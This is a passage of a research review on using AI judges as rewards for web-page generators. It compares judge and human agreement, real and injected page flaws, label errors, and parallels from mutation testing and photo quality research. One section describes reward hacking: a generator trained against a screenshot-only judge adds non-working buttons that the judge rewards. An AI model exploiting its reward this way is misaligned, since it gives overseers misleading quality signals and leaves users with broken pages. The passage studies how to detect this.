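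Ties explain much of the 14-point gap between the best judge and people. GPT-4.1 matched 460 of the 654 labels, including 455 of the 545 pairs with a winner (83.5%) but only 5 of the 109 ties. In more than half of its 194 errors, it picked a winner where the annotators saw none. When a reward model only has to rank pages, 83.5% is a more useful figure than the overall agreement rate, though the missed ties would still add noise to a generator's training.

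Letting the judge use the page didn't help. The team had an agent, UI-TARS-1.5, work through the checklist on each running page, then compared the results. These verdicts matched 60.6% of the labels, about the same as GPT-4.1 when it used the code and screenshot to score each page separately. The team blames errors that build up from step to step. A checklist item is too vague or too specific, or the agent clicks in the wrong place, and the mistake affects the final verdict.

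### What the judges got wrong

A separate test of single features shows how the errors of code readers and agents differ. For 105 of the requests, the team generated new pages and wrote 502 small tests, for example that clicking a "Market" tab should bring up a list of cryptocurrencies. People tried each one and found that 279 worked and 223 didn't. The reported precision and recall imply these counts:

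| Judge | Working features accepted | Broken features accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 251 (90%) | 97 (43%) | 377 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 196 (70%) | 42 (19%) | 377 |

The two judges are equally accurate but have nearly opposite weaknesses. GPT-4.1 accepts code that looks relevant without checking that it runs. UI-TARS-1.5 judges by what happens on the page, but reports a feature as broken if it can't find a button. The team combined them by accepting an interactive feature if either judge did. This raised GPT-4.1's agreement on the main benchmark, with checklists and separate scoring, from 65.0% to only 66.2%.

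Judges also took requirements too literally. One checklist asked for a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", and the page labeled the row "Presentation" instead. People accepted it, but both the language model and the agent rejected it. Degraded pairs can't test for this error because both pages come from the same original and usually share its wording, while independent generators often use different words for the same feature.

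GPT-4.1 also changed its verdict on about one pair in six when the pages switched places. For the three models tested, these reversals were no more common on ties than on pairs with a winner. Asking twice and recording a tie if the answers conflict, the remedy mentioned earlier for image judges, lowered GPT-4.1's agreement from 70.3% to 68.3%.

### Newer judges and the trouble with correlations

All the general models in the table above date from 2024 or 2025, and some newer ones have done well on related tasks. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a benchmark of complete web applications, evaluators decide whether each step of a test succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human reviewers on 85% to 86% of the steps, close to the 89% to 94% agreement among the reviewers themselves. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on only 36%. If each step has two possible outcomes,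 that is worse than guessing and points to a systematic fault in how the model ran or read the tests. Checking a step is easier than comparing two whole pages, because the expected result is already specified.

Judges can appear to do even better when they score whole sites. Lei and colleagues compared the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, their judge for WebCompass, with human scores on 200 samples and found correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, lowest for newly generated sites. The judge costs $4.66 per sample, so scoring 16 candidates for one request would cost about $75. As noted in the first section, *WebGen-R1* reports a correlation of 0.762 between its reward, which is meant for training a generator, and developers' ratings of 101 generated sites.

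As with the designers' scores in AUV-Bench, such correlations depend largely on differences between unrelated sites, so they can hide errors on similar pages. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a formula converts a correlation into pairwise accuracy:

```
pairwise accuracy = 0.5 + arcsin(r) / pi

all sites:                     r = 0.762   accuracy = 77.6%
half the spread in quality:    r = 0.507   accuracy = 66.9%
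```

The second line assumes that the reward's errors stay the same size but the pages differ half as much in quality, as they might if one model wrote them all for the same request. The reward then ranks one pair in three wrongly. The real figure for *WebGen-R1* could be higher or lower, and only a pairwise test would measure it.

Rankings of generators can also make a judge look better than it is. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, reports that different versions of a judge with a written rubric put the tested models in almost the same order. Such a ranking averages over many pages, so random errors cancel out, but they remain in the reward for a single page.

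### PerceptUI on two kinds of pair

Bougie and colleagues tested the same method on UIClip's data and on generated pages. Their judge, PerceptUI, is an open model with 8 billion parameters that works only from screenshots. During training, a larger model is given the answer people chose and writes a short explanation of why that answer fits better than the alternatives. PerceptUI learns to produce the explanation followed by the answer. An automatic procedure then rewrites PerceptUI's instructions to correct recurring mistakes.

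| Judge | UIClip's data | *WebDevJudge*, screenshots only |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.7% | |
| GPT-5 | 55.4% | |
| Five models from 2024 and 2025 | | 59.5% to 62.1% |
| UIClip | 75.1% | |
| PerceptUI | 79.3% | Modestly above the other judges |

The two columns have different baselines because one test allows ties, so 60% on generated pages isn't a worse result than 55% on UIClip's data. Special training helped more on UIClip's data, where it put PerceptUI 24 points ahead of GPT-5. On the generated pages, all the screenshot judges had low agreement with the labels and PerceptUI's lead was small, even though Bougie and colleagues say they trained it on a separate portion of each dataset.

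Their explanation is that some preferences between generated pages depend on whether the page does what the user asked, how it behaves in use and how it is built, which a screenshot doesn't fully reveal. They also tracked the effect of rewriting instructions on four benchmarks and found that it helped least on the generated pages. This supports their explanation, because better instructions can't supply evidence that is missing from the screenshot.

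It is unclear which data the first column covers. Bougie and colleagues describe UIClip's data as app screens rated by designers, but the 75.1% they quote for UIClip is an average over those screens and degraded web pages. If PerceptUI's 79.3% comes from the designers' pairs alone, it is close to the 80% limit set by disagreement among the designers. If it also covers the degraded pages, it partly reflects skill at spotting deliberately added flaws.

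### Faults in generated pages

A pair's label doesn't say what is wrong with the losing page, but several studies have counted the faults in generated pages directly.

*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested 90 websites that three coding agents built with four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The sites were course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals. A script used each site as a visitor would and ran three accessibility checkers along the way. All 90 sites had text with too little contrast, affecting an average of 63 elements per site. In 58 sites, some controls lacked a proper name or role for screen readers, and in 22, some content couldn't be reached by keyboard. Yet 80 of the 90 sites passed every functional test.

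Injection scripts often add contrast faults too, but the ones on generated pages look different. The same pale text recurred across cards, tables and tabs, and Huq and colleagues suspect that many elements share one badly chosen colour. A judge that has learned from AUV-Bench's flaws to look for an element that differs from the rest could miss this. When every site has the fault, a preference based on it can only depend on the amount. Counting faults of all kinds, the number of faulty elements ranged from 2 to 425 per site.

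A second study concerns pages that break on other devices. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Render Everywhere?*, gave eight tools screenshots of web pages to reproduce as code, then opened the results in nine combinations of device and browser. Of the 203 pages they analysed, 139 (68%) failed in at least one, compared with 24 of 60 pages written by people. Nearly all the failures appeared when a page moved from a desktop computer to a phone. The most common cause, found in 64 of the 139 pages, was that this line was missing or wrong:

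```
<meta name="viewport" content="width=device-width, initial-scale=1">
```

Without the viewport meta tag, a phone lays out the page at desktop width and shrinks it until the text is too small to read. Another 41 pages arranged elements in a row but never let the row wrap onto a second line. Both faults would be easy to inject by deleting one line, but a desktop screenshot would usually look the same before and after.

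Guo and colleagues also had a model judge the quality of each page. Across the eight tools, its average scores had almost no correlation with failure rates (0.01, calculated from the published averages). Pages that GPT-5.1 wrote directly scored above average, yet all 43 failed on some device. Pages from v0, a commercial tool, scored below average but had the lowest failure rate, 26%. Eight tools are too few for a firm conclusion, but a judge that sees a page on only one screen cannot detect failures on other devices.

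Recent models can detect these faults when given definitions of the failures and browser measurements from both devices. In this setup, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.86. Adding screenshots lowered their scores to 0.78 and 0.73, probably because harmless visual differences distracted them. A script that checked the same measurements and screenshots scored 0.90 and took about an eighth of a second.

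The feature tests described earlier supply the third count. Of the 223 features that failed, 36% had a control that did nothing and 31% lacked an element altogether. In other cases an earlier step failed or content didn't load. (About 8% were faults in the tests themselves.) Here is how the counts compare with the flaws that people inject:

| Natural flaw | Frequency | Do the injected sets include it? |
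|---|---|---|
| Text with too little contrast | 90 of 90 sites | Yes, often in an extreme form |
| Control without a proper name or role | 58 of 90 sites | Partly, in WebCompass and the critic's training data |
| Button too small or too close to others | 13 of 90 sites | Yes, in the critic's training data |
| Page fails on another device or browser | 139 of 203 pages | No, apart from overflowing or overlapping content |
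| Overlapping elements | 5.5% of failed renderings | Yes, in several sets |
| Control that does nothing | 36% of failed features | Yes, in WebCompass |
| Missing feature or element | 31% of failed features | Rarely |

The percentages have different bases, so they don't form a single ranking. Still, overlap seems much rarer here than you would expect from how often injection scripts add it. In OwlEye's Android screenshots, by contrast, covered components were the most common flaw.

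The mix of faults also changes with the generator. In the 2025 feature tests, 44% of the features failed, but most of the 2026 sites passed every test. The tasks differ, and coding agents now test their own work. In the 2026 study, nearly half of their actions were checks. None of those checks covered accessibility, which may be why the contrast faults survived. Fixing one kind of fault can also cause another. When Huq and colleagues gave the agents general instructions for auditing accessibility, the average accessibility score of 24 sites rose by 4 points out of 100, but their average score for function fell by 19.

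### Preferences without a fault to count

Many comparisons aren't decided by a fault. *WebCoder* (2026) presents a model for front-end development and reports 160 comparisons in which professional annotators judged its sites against those of four other models. The annotators checked the requirements first, then considered appearance. They called 54 of the pairs (34%) a tie. Ties made up 17.5% of the comparisons with Gemini 3 Flash and at least 37.5% of those with each of the other three models.

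Peng and colleagues built the 600 pairs of phone screens in *DesignPref* from pages by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 20 raters had to choose a screen and say whether it was "better" or "much better", and three quarters of the answers were only "better". On the most contested pairs, raters disagreed about colour themes, the amount of content, whether large pictures helped and how strongly one main button should stand out. When both screens were readable, raters often chose the one that looked more modern. A detector can't settle such questions, because neither answer is a mistake.

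This also limits how well a single judge can do. Two raters agreed 62.4% of the time, so by the same reasoning as for UIClip's designers, no judge that gives everyone the same answer can match more than about 75% of individual choices. GPT-5 matched 57.7%. The team then trained a separate version of UIClip for each rater, on 360 of that rater's choices. These versions matched 60.2% of their own rater's other choices, while one model trained on everyone's choices, 20 times as many, matched 57.5%. This suggests that the labels partly record personal taste.

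Companies can avoid the problem of taste by running A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups and count how many people sign up or buy. For WiserUI-Bench, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?*) collected 300 pairs with known winners from three websites that publish such tests. The pages come from real companies, not from page generators, and most pairs compare two professional designs that both work. The winner in one pair offered fewer options at sign-up, and the winner in another had a larger "add to cart" button.

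Judges saw each pair in both orders, and an answer counted as consistent only if they chose the winner both times. Random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.6% because it chose the second picture about nine times in ten. When Bougie and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, GPT-5 scored 31.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.4%. PerceptUI scored 44.3%.

The models were much better at explaining a result than at predicting it. When told which version had won, o1 in 78% of cases gave at least one of the reasons experts had written down. A convincing critique is therefore weak evidence that a judge can pick the better page.

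A/B tests have biases of their own. Websites are more likely to publish striking successes than tests that found no difference, and one of the three sources Jeon and colleagues used is a software company's collection of customer success stories. The tests also favor persuasive designs. A bright "Subscribe" button beside an almost invisible "No thanks" counts as a flaw in the critic's training data, but this manipulative version could win a test that counts subscriptions.

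## Why success on injected flaws may not carry over to real ones

In ScreenProof, the ranking of judges on injected flaws only roughly matched their ranking on natural flaws, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlation doesn't explain the gap. The two kinds of flaw may occur in different proportions, the editing may leave clues, or some labels may be wrong. A judge that scores well at first can also become less reliable once a generator is trained against it.

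### The mix of flaws

A judge's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on each type of flaw, weighted by how common the types are:

```
overall accuracy = sum over flaw types of
                   (share of that type) x (accuracy on it)
```

In this invented example, the judge's skill at each type of flaw stays the same and only the share of each type changes. A page has weak visual hierarchy when it doesn't show what matters most, as when the total, the pay button and a newsletter offer are equally prominent.

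| Flaw | Accuracy | Share of injected flaws | Share of natural flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.95 | 40% | 10% |
| Contrast | 0.90 | 40% | 10% |
| Dead button | 0.50 | 20% | 30% |
| Weak visual hierarchy | 0.55 | 0% | 50% |

```
injected:  0.4 x 0.95 + 0.4 x 0.90 + 0.2 x 0.50               = 0.84
natural:   0.1 x 0.95 + 0.1 x 0.90 + 0.3 x 0.50 + 0.5 x 0.55  = 0.61
```

If a team has measured accuracy on every flaw type, it can correct the estimate by weighting each type by its share of natural flaws instead of its share of injected ones. To find the natural shares, someone has to record the flaws in a sample of the generator's pages. This takes moderate effort, since with 300 flaws, a share of 30% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

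Reweighting fails for a flaw type that nobody injected, because the judge's accuracy on that type is unknown. Without the accuracy on weak hierarchy, we know only that the other three types contribute 0.335 to the overall accuracy on natural flaws. Weak hierarchy makes up half of those flaws, so it could add anything from 0 to 0.5, which puts the overall accuracy between 0.335 and 0.835. If we assume the judge does at least as well as guessing on weak hierarchy, the range narrows to between 0.585 and 0.835, which is still too wide to be useful.

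Success on injected flaws also fails to carry over when real flaws are subtler. A judge that catches 90% of text with a contrast of 2.3:1 may miss most text at 4.2:1, although both count as contrast flaws. Testing the judge on a few dozen natural examples of each flaw type would reveal this. In AUV-Bench's blind study, people could barely tell injected flaws from real ones, but the study covered only how individual flaws look and not how common each kind is.

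The formula also assumes that a single flaw decides each pair. Two generated pages often both have flaws, so a judge may have to weigh a broken button on one against pale text on the other. Degraded pairs with one clean page never require this comparison, so no set of weights can show how well a judge makes it.

Software researchers have described similar imbalances in the bugs they insert into programs. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), the standard rules for inserting bugs may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few errors in algorithms. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) raises the possibility that artificial bugs are spread more evenly across a program than real ones. A script that picks web elements at random could have the same problem, because it would often damage footer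 links, while a generator may make most of its mistakes in complicated parts such as the payment form.

### Traces of editing

A judge can do well on degraded pairs by recognising that a page has been edited. Random noise leaves margins of 17 or 23 pixels where a designer would have written 16 or 24. A language model may instead make several changes at once or replace too much of the original code, as *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) warns in its comparison of ways to insert faults into the cloud software OpenStack. A judge could then react to the rewriting and overlook the flaw.

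The untouched page is labeled as better in every pair, so a judge may learn to prefer whichever page seems less altered. This clue is absent when a generator writes both pages from scratch.

Neutral edits can expose the shortcut. On the checkout page, a script might change the corners of all the cards from 8 to 10 pixels, or replace one readable blue with another. People should confirm that these edits do no harm. The following comparisons then separate the two kinds of judge:

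| Pair | Judge that detects flaws prefers | Judge that detects editing prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Original and flawed copy | Original | Original |
| Original and neutral copy | Each about half the time | Original |
| Copy with one small flaw and copy with many neutral edits | Neutral copy | Flawed copy |
| Page with a natural flaw and repaired copy | Repaired copy | Page with the flaw |

An ordinary test with degraded pairs covers only the case in the first row, where both judges get full marks. Neutral edits are also useful in training. If a script makes several harmless changes to both pages before adding the flaw to one, the amount of editing is a poor predictor of the label.

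Another test is to leave one type of flaw, such as overlapping elements, out of training and then measure the judge's accuracy on it. If accuracy falls to 50%, the judge has probably learned particular defects rather than a broader sense of layout. A stricter version also changes how the flaws are made, for instance by training on scripted flaws and testing on flaws that designers made by hand. ProofJudge's results show why the method matters. It led on flaws from the scripts that made its training data but came last of five judges on real screenshots.

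A judge's explanations can also show whether it found the flaw. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 language models whether pieces of hardware code were correct. Two of the 12 then checked the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections without knowing which model had written each one, and a third settled disagreements. They could see both versions of the code and the failed simulation. A person reviewed every explanation they marked as false.

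The reviewer named the real defect in 94% of cases. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy code and correctly explained only 41% of it. A judge that rejects a lot of code will catch many bugs by luck, and checking its explanations shows whether it found the actual bug. For web pages, asking the judge to draw a box around the flaw serves the same purpose, as in AUV-Bench.

### Wrong labels

Suppose that a share e of the labels are reversed and that the judge's true accuracy is a. The judge agrees with a correct label when it is right and with a reversed label when it is wrong:

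```
measured accuracy = a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e

a = 0.90, e = 0.10:   0.90 x 0.90 + 0.10 x 0.10 = 0.82
a = 0.80, e = 0.10:   0.80 x 0.90 + 0.20 x 0.10 = 0.74
```

Wrong labels therefore lower both scores and shrink the gap between the judges from 10 points to 8. A team that knows e can recover the true accuracy:

```
a = (measured accuracy - e) / (1 - 2e)
  = (0.82 - 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90
```

Harmless changes have a smaller effect than reversed labels. If neither page is better and the judge guesses, it still agrees with the label half the time, so a share t of ties has the same effect as a share e = t/2 of reversed labels. In the UIClip check, 9 of 100 copies were about as good as their originals, so e is about 0.045. The measured accuracy of 87.1% on degraded pages would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 91% on pairs with a real difference.

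This correction only works if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. Training on the same faulty labels can break that condition. Take the script from the first section that makes grey text more readable by darkening it. Suppose that it reverses 10% of the labels and that the judge has learned to dislike darker text. On the other pairs it is right 90% of the time:

```
measured accuracy = 0.90 x 0.90 + 0.10 x 1 = 0.91
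true accuracy     = 0.90 x 0.90 + 0.10 x 0 = 0.81
```

Here the wrong labels raise the measured score by 10 points. Adding more test pairs from the same script would not reveal the problem, but having people check a sample could.

Wrong labels can also make reviewers appear to have a weakness they don't have. In 6 of Mahmud's first 120 pairs, the code labelled buggy worked exactly like the correct version and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the reviewers' apparent misses. Most models seemed to overlook 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, until Mahmud traced those misses to three of the mislabelled pairs. A few bad labels had this much effect because the reviewers rarely missed a real bug.

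### Training a generator against the judge

Using a judge as a reward changes the pages it has to judge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 generated pages contain 20 overlaps and 10 dead buttons. The judge sees only screenshots, so training reduces the overlaps to 2 and leaves the dead buttons alone. The judge's accuracy on the remaining flaws then falls, even though its skill at each type is the same as before:

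```
before:  20/30 x 0.95 + 10/30 x 0.50 = 0.800
after:    2/12 x 0.95 + 10/12 x 0.50 = 0.575
```

The pages now have 12 flaws instead of 30. But the judge can't detect most of the remaining flaws, so further training with the same reward would achieve little. The accuracy the team measured before training no longer applies.

Hidden flaws can also become more common. If a judge prefers pages that appear to offer more, a generator can raise its score by adding a voucher field, a wish-list button and a chat icon. A judge that sees only screenshots gives the same reward whether or not they work, and a button without a click handler takes less code. If dead buttons rose from 10 to 25 while overlapping elements fell from 20 to 2, total flaws would fall from 30 to 27, but customers who couldn't pay would probably consider the new pages worse.

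The designer study was only a mild test of this risk, because its generators learned from just the highest-scoring page in each batch. Reinforcement learning over many rounds gives a generator more chances to produce pages with flaws the judge misses.

To detect the problem, a team needs a measure that isn't part of the reward. This could be a script that clicks every button and counts the ones that do nothing, or a panel of designers who try the pages at regular intervals. A second screenshot judge trained on the same injected flaws would probably miss the same things as the first. If the reward keeps rising while the separate measure gets worse, the generator is exploiting the judge. The team can then record the flaws in the latest pages, add those types of flaw to the injected set and retrain the judge.

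### Artificial bugs in software

Software testers have studied the gap between injected and real flaws for much longer than web researchers have. Their tools make many copies of a program, each with a small change such as a deleted statement or "less than" in place of "greater than". Testers call these copies mutants and judge a set of tests by the share it catches. The method is useful only if tests that catch mutants also catch real bugs.

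*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 230,000 mutants and 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, the researchers compared the tests with and without the one that exposed it. If mutants were a good substitute for that bug, the added test should also catch at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. This happened for 73% of the bugs.

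Part of this success came from tests that ran previously untested code. Such tests caught additional mutants 94% of the time, compared with 59% for tests that ran no new lines.

Simple edits fell short on the other 95 bugs. Better or additional rules could imitate 32 of them, for example by swapping two inputs of the same type, but Just and colleagues found no suitable rule for the remaining 63. In 37 of those, the developers had to change or rewrite an algorithm. Weak visual hierarchy may be a similar problem for web pages, since a designer often has to rearrange the whole page to fix it.

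Just and colleagues also found that test sets that caught more mutants tended to catch more real bugs, but a larger set will usually catch more of both. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues repeated the comparison on Java and C programs in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). Once they took the number of tests into account, the correlations became weak. They also found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs.

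Even so, the test sets that caught the most mutants found significantly more real bugs than random sets of the same size. Mutants therefore helped improve tests, even though the mutation score was a poor predictor of how many real bugs the tests would find. Degraded pairs may likewise train a useful judge, even if its score on them poorly predicts its accuracy on generated pages.

Two other studies seem to conflict because they measure different things. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants (injected bugs) with 144 real faults and found a strong link for only 9.92% of the mutants. *Long Term Effects of Mutation Testing*, a Google study of 15 million mutants, found evidence that mutants are linked to real faults and could have helped developers catch them earlier. Both findings can be true because a large set of mutants may include a good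 substitute for most real bugs even if most of the mutants resemble no real bug. For web pages, researchers would need to report both how many natural flaws have an injected counterpart and how many injected flaws have a natural one.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) also measures how similarly a mutant and a real bug behave. A version for web pages could use judges instead of tests. If the same judges catch both an injected flaw and a natural one, and the rest miss both, the two flaws are probably similarly hard to catch.

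The real bugs in such studies aren't a random sample of those that occur in practice either. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 possible bug fixes and kept only the 357 that they could reproduce and separate from other changes. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) mentions an attempt to reproduce faults from curated deep learning datasets, which succeeded for only 52% of them. *WebDevJudge* excluded pages that failed to load, so its sample of real web flaws is incomplete too.

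The closest parallel to web judges is Mahmud's hardware benchmark, where the judges are language models and most of the real bugs come from a code generator. For 42 designs, Mahmud had the correct code, a version with a real bug and a version with an injected one. The 12 models together gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. They missed the real bug in 28 verdicts (5.6%) and the injected bug in 9 (1.8%). They rejected the correct code about equally often in both tests, 22% and 21% of the time.

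Mahmud suggests that an injected bug changes one visible symbol, while a generator's bug is in code written to look right. A convincing but unfinished checkout form on a generated page is hard to catch for the same reason. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were few misses and the verdicts on each design were related, but 10 of the 12 models followed the overall pattern.

*Ma11y* (Tafreshipour and Deshpande, 2024) applies mutation testing to real websites, using 25 rules that deliberately break accessibility principles. Existing testing tools missed nearly half of the resulting faults. This result can't be converted into a miss rate for natural faults without knowing how common each kind of fault is. For example, pale text appeared on all 90 of the generated sites from the previous section, so a tool that catches pale text but misses many rare faults could do much better on those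 sites than on Ma11y's altered ones.

The software evidence applies best to flaws with a clear test, such as a dead button or a missing text description. A program usually has a correct output, and a failed test shows that something is wrong. Visual hierarchy has no such test, and even designers may disagree about whether a page's hierarchy is flawed.

### Artificial damage to photographs

Research on photo quality is closer to visual design, because people judge photographs by looking at them. RankIQA, a 2017 model, learned from photographs that a program had damaged to different degrees. Of two copies of a photograph, the more heavily damaged one was automatically labeled as worse.

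Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HIFC-IQA*, report how well RankIQA and other models transfer to natural flaws. The models trained on KADID-10k, a collection of artificially damaged photographs, and then scored three collections of naturally flawed ones. The table shows the rank correlation with people's scores for four of the models:

| Model | KonIQ-10k | LIVEC | BID |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankIQA | 0.603 | 0.491 | 0.510 |
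| HyperIQA | 0.545 | 0.490 | 0.379 |
| DBCNN | 0.639 | 0.572 | 0.620 |
| Q-Align | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.576 |

All four learned something that applies to natural flaws, but the correlations are moderate. Training on natural photographs can give much better results. The model in *Content-Distortion High-Order Interaction for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2025) was trained on KonIQ-10k and reached 0.876 on LIVEC, though it is a different model, so the training data may not explain the whole gap. The paper also notes that models trained on natural photographs tend to struggle with artificial damage.

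Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation for the weak transfer, because KADID-10k comes with human quality scores. *Towards Syn-to-Real IQA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in how a trained model represents photographs internally. The model grouped good photographs by the original they came from and bad ones by the type of damage, with no smooth transition from good to bad. It had apparently learned to recognise particular photographs and types of damage, a form of the shortcut problem.

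They blame the practice of building such datasets by applying every combination of damage type and strength to a small number of originals. Their bound on the model's error on new photographs supports this, because one of its main terms is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of independent originals. Using four times as many originals would halve that term, but adding more damaged copies of the same originals would not change it. Their remedy is to add new originals and remove some of the near-duplicates.

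For web pages, the number of different originals therefore matters more than the number of pairs. UIClip does well by this measure, with nearly 300,000 pages. The clones in uxWeb imitate only 137 websites, and the repair tasks in WebCompass come from 50 prototypes, so a judge trained on either could learn patterns specific to those few sites.

HIFC-IQA also uses a step similar to reweighting. It selects the types of artificial damage most similar to the flaws in the new photographs and uses only those as references. It also makes a general comparison between the photographs and the phrases "high-quality image" and "low-quality image". With both steps, it achieved the highest average correlation among the methods tested, without any training on the new photographs. A web team could similarly choose injected flaws that resemble its own generator's mistakes.

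The comparison with photographs is limited because blur or compression often affects a whole picture, while a web flaw may be confined to one button. A photograph also has no behaviour to test and no user request to satisfy, so the photograph experiments offer no evidence about dead buttons or missing features.

Deleting the viewport line from a page's code produces exactly the same fault as a generator omitting it, whereas a blur filter only approximates camera shake. Success on injected flaws may therefore carry over better for simple coding errors than the photographic results suggest, provided the judge sees the page on a phone.
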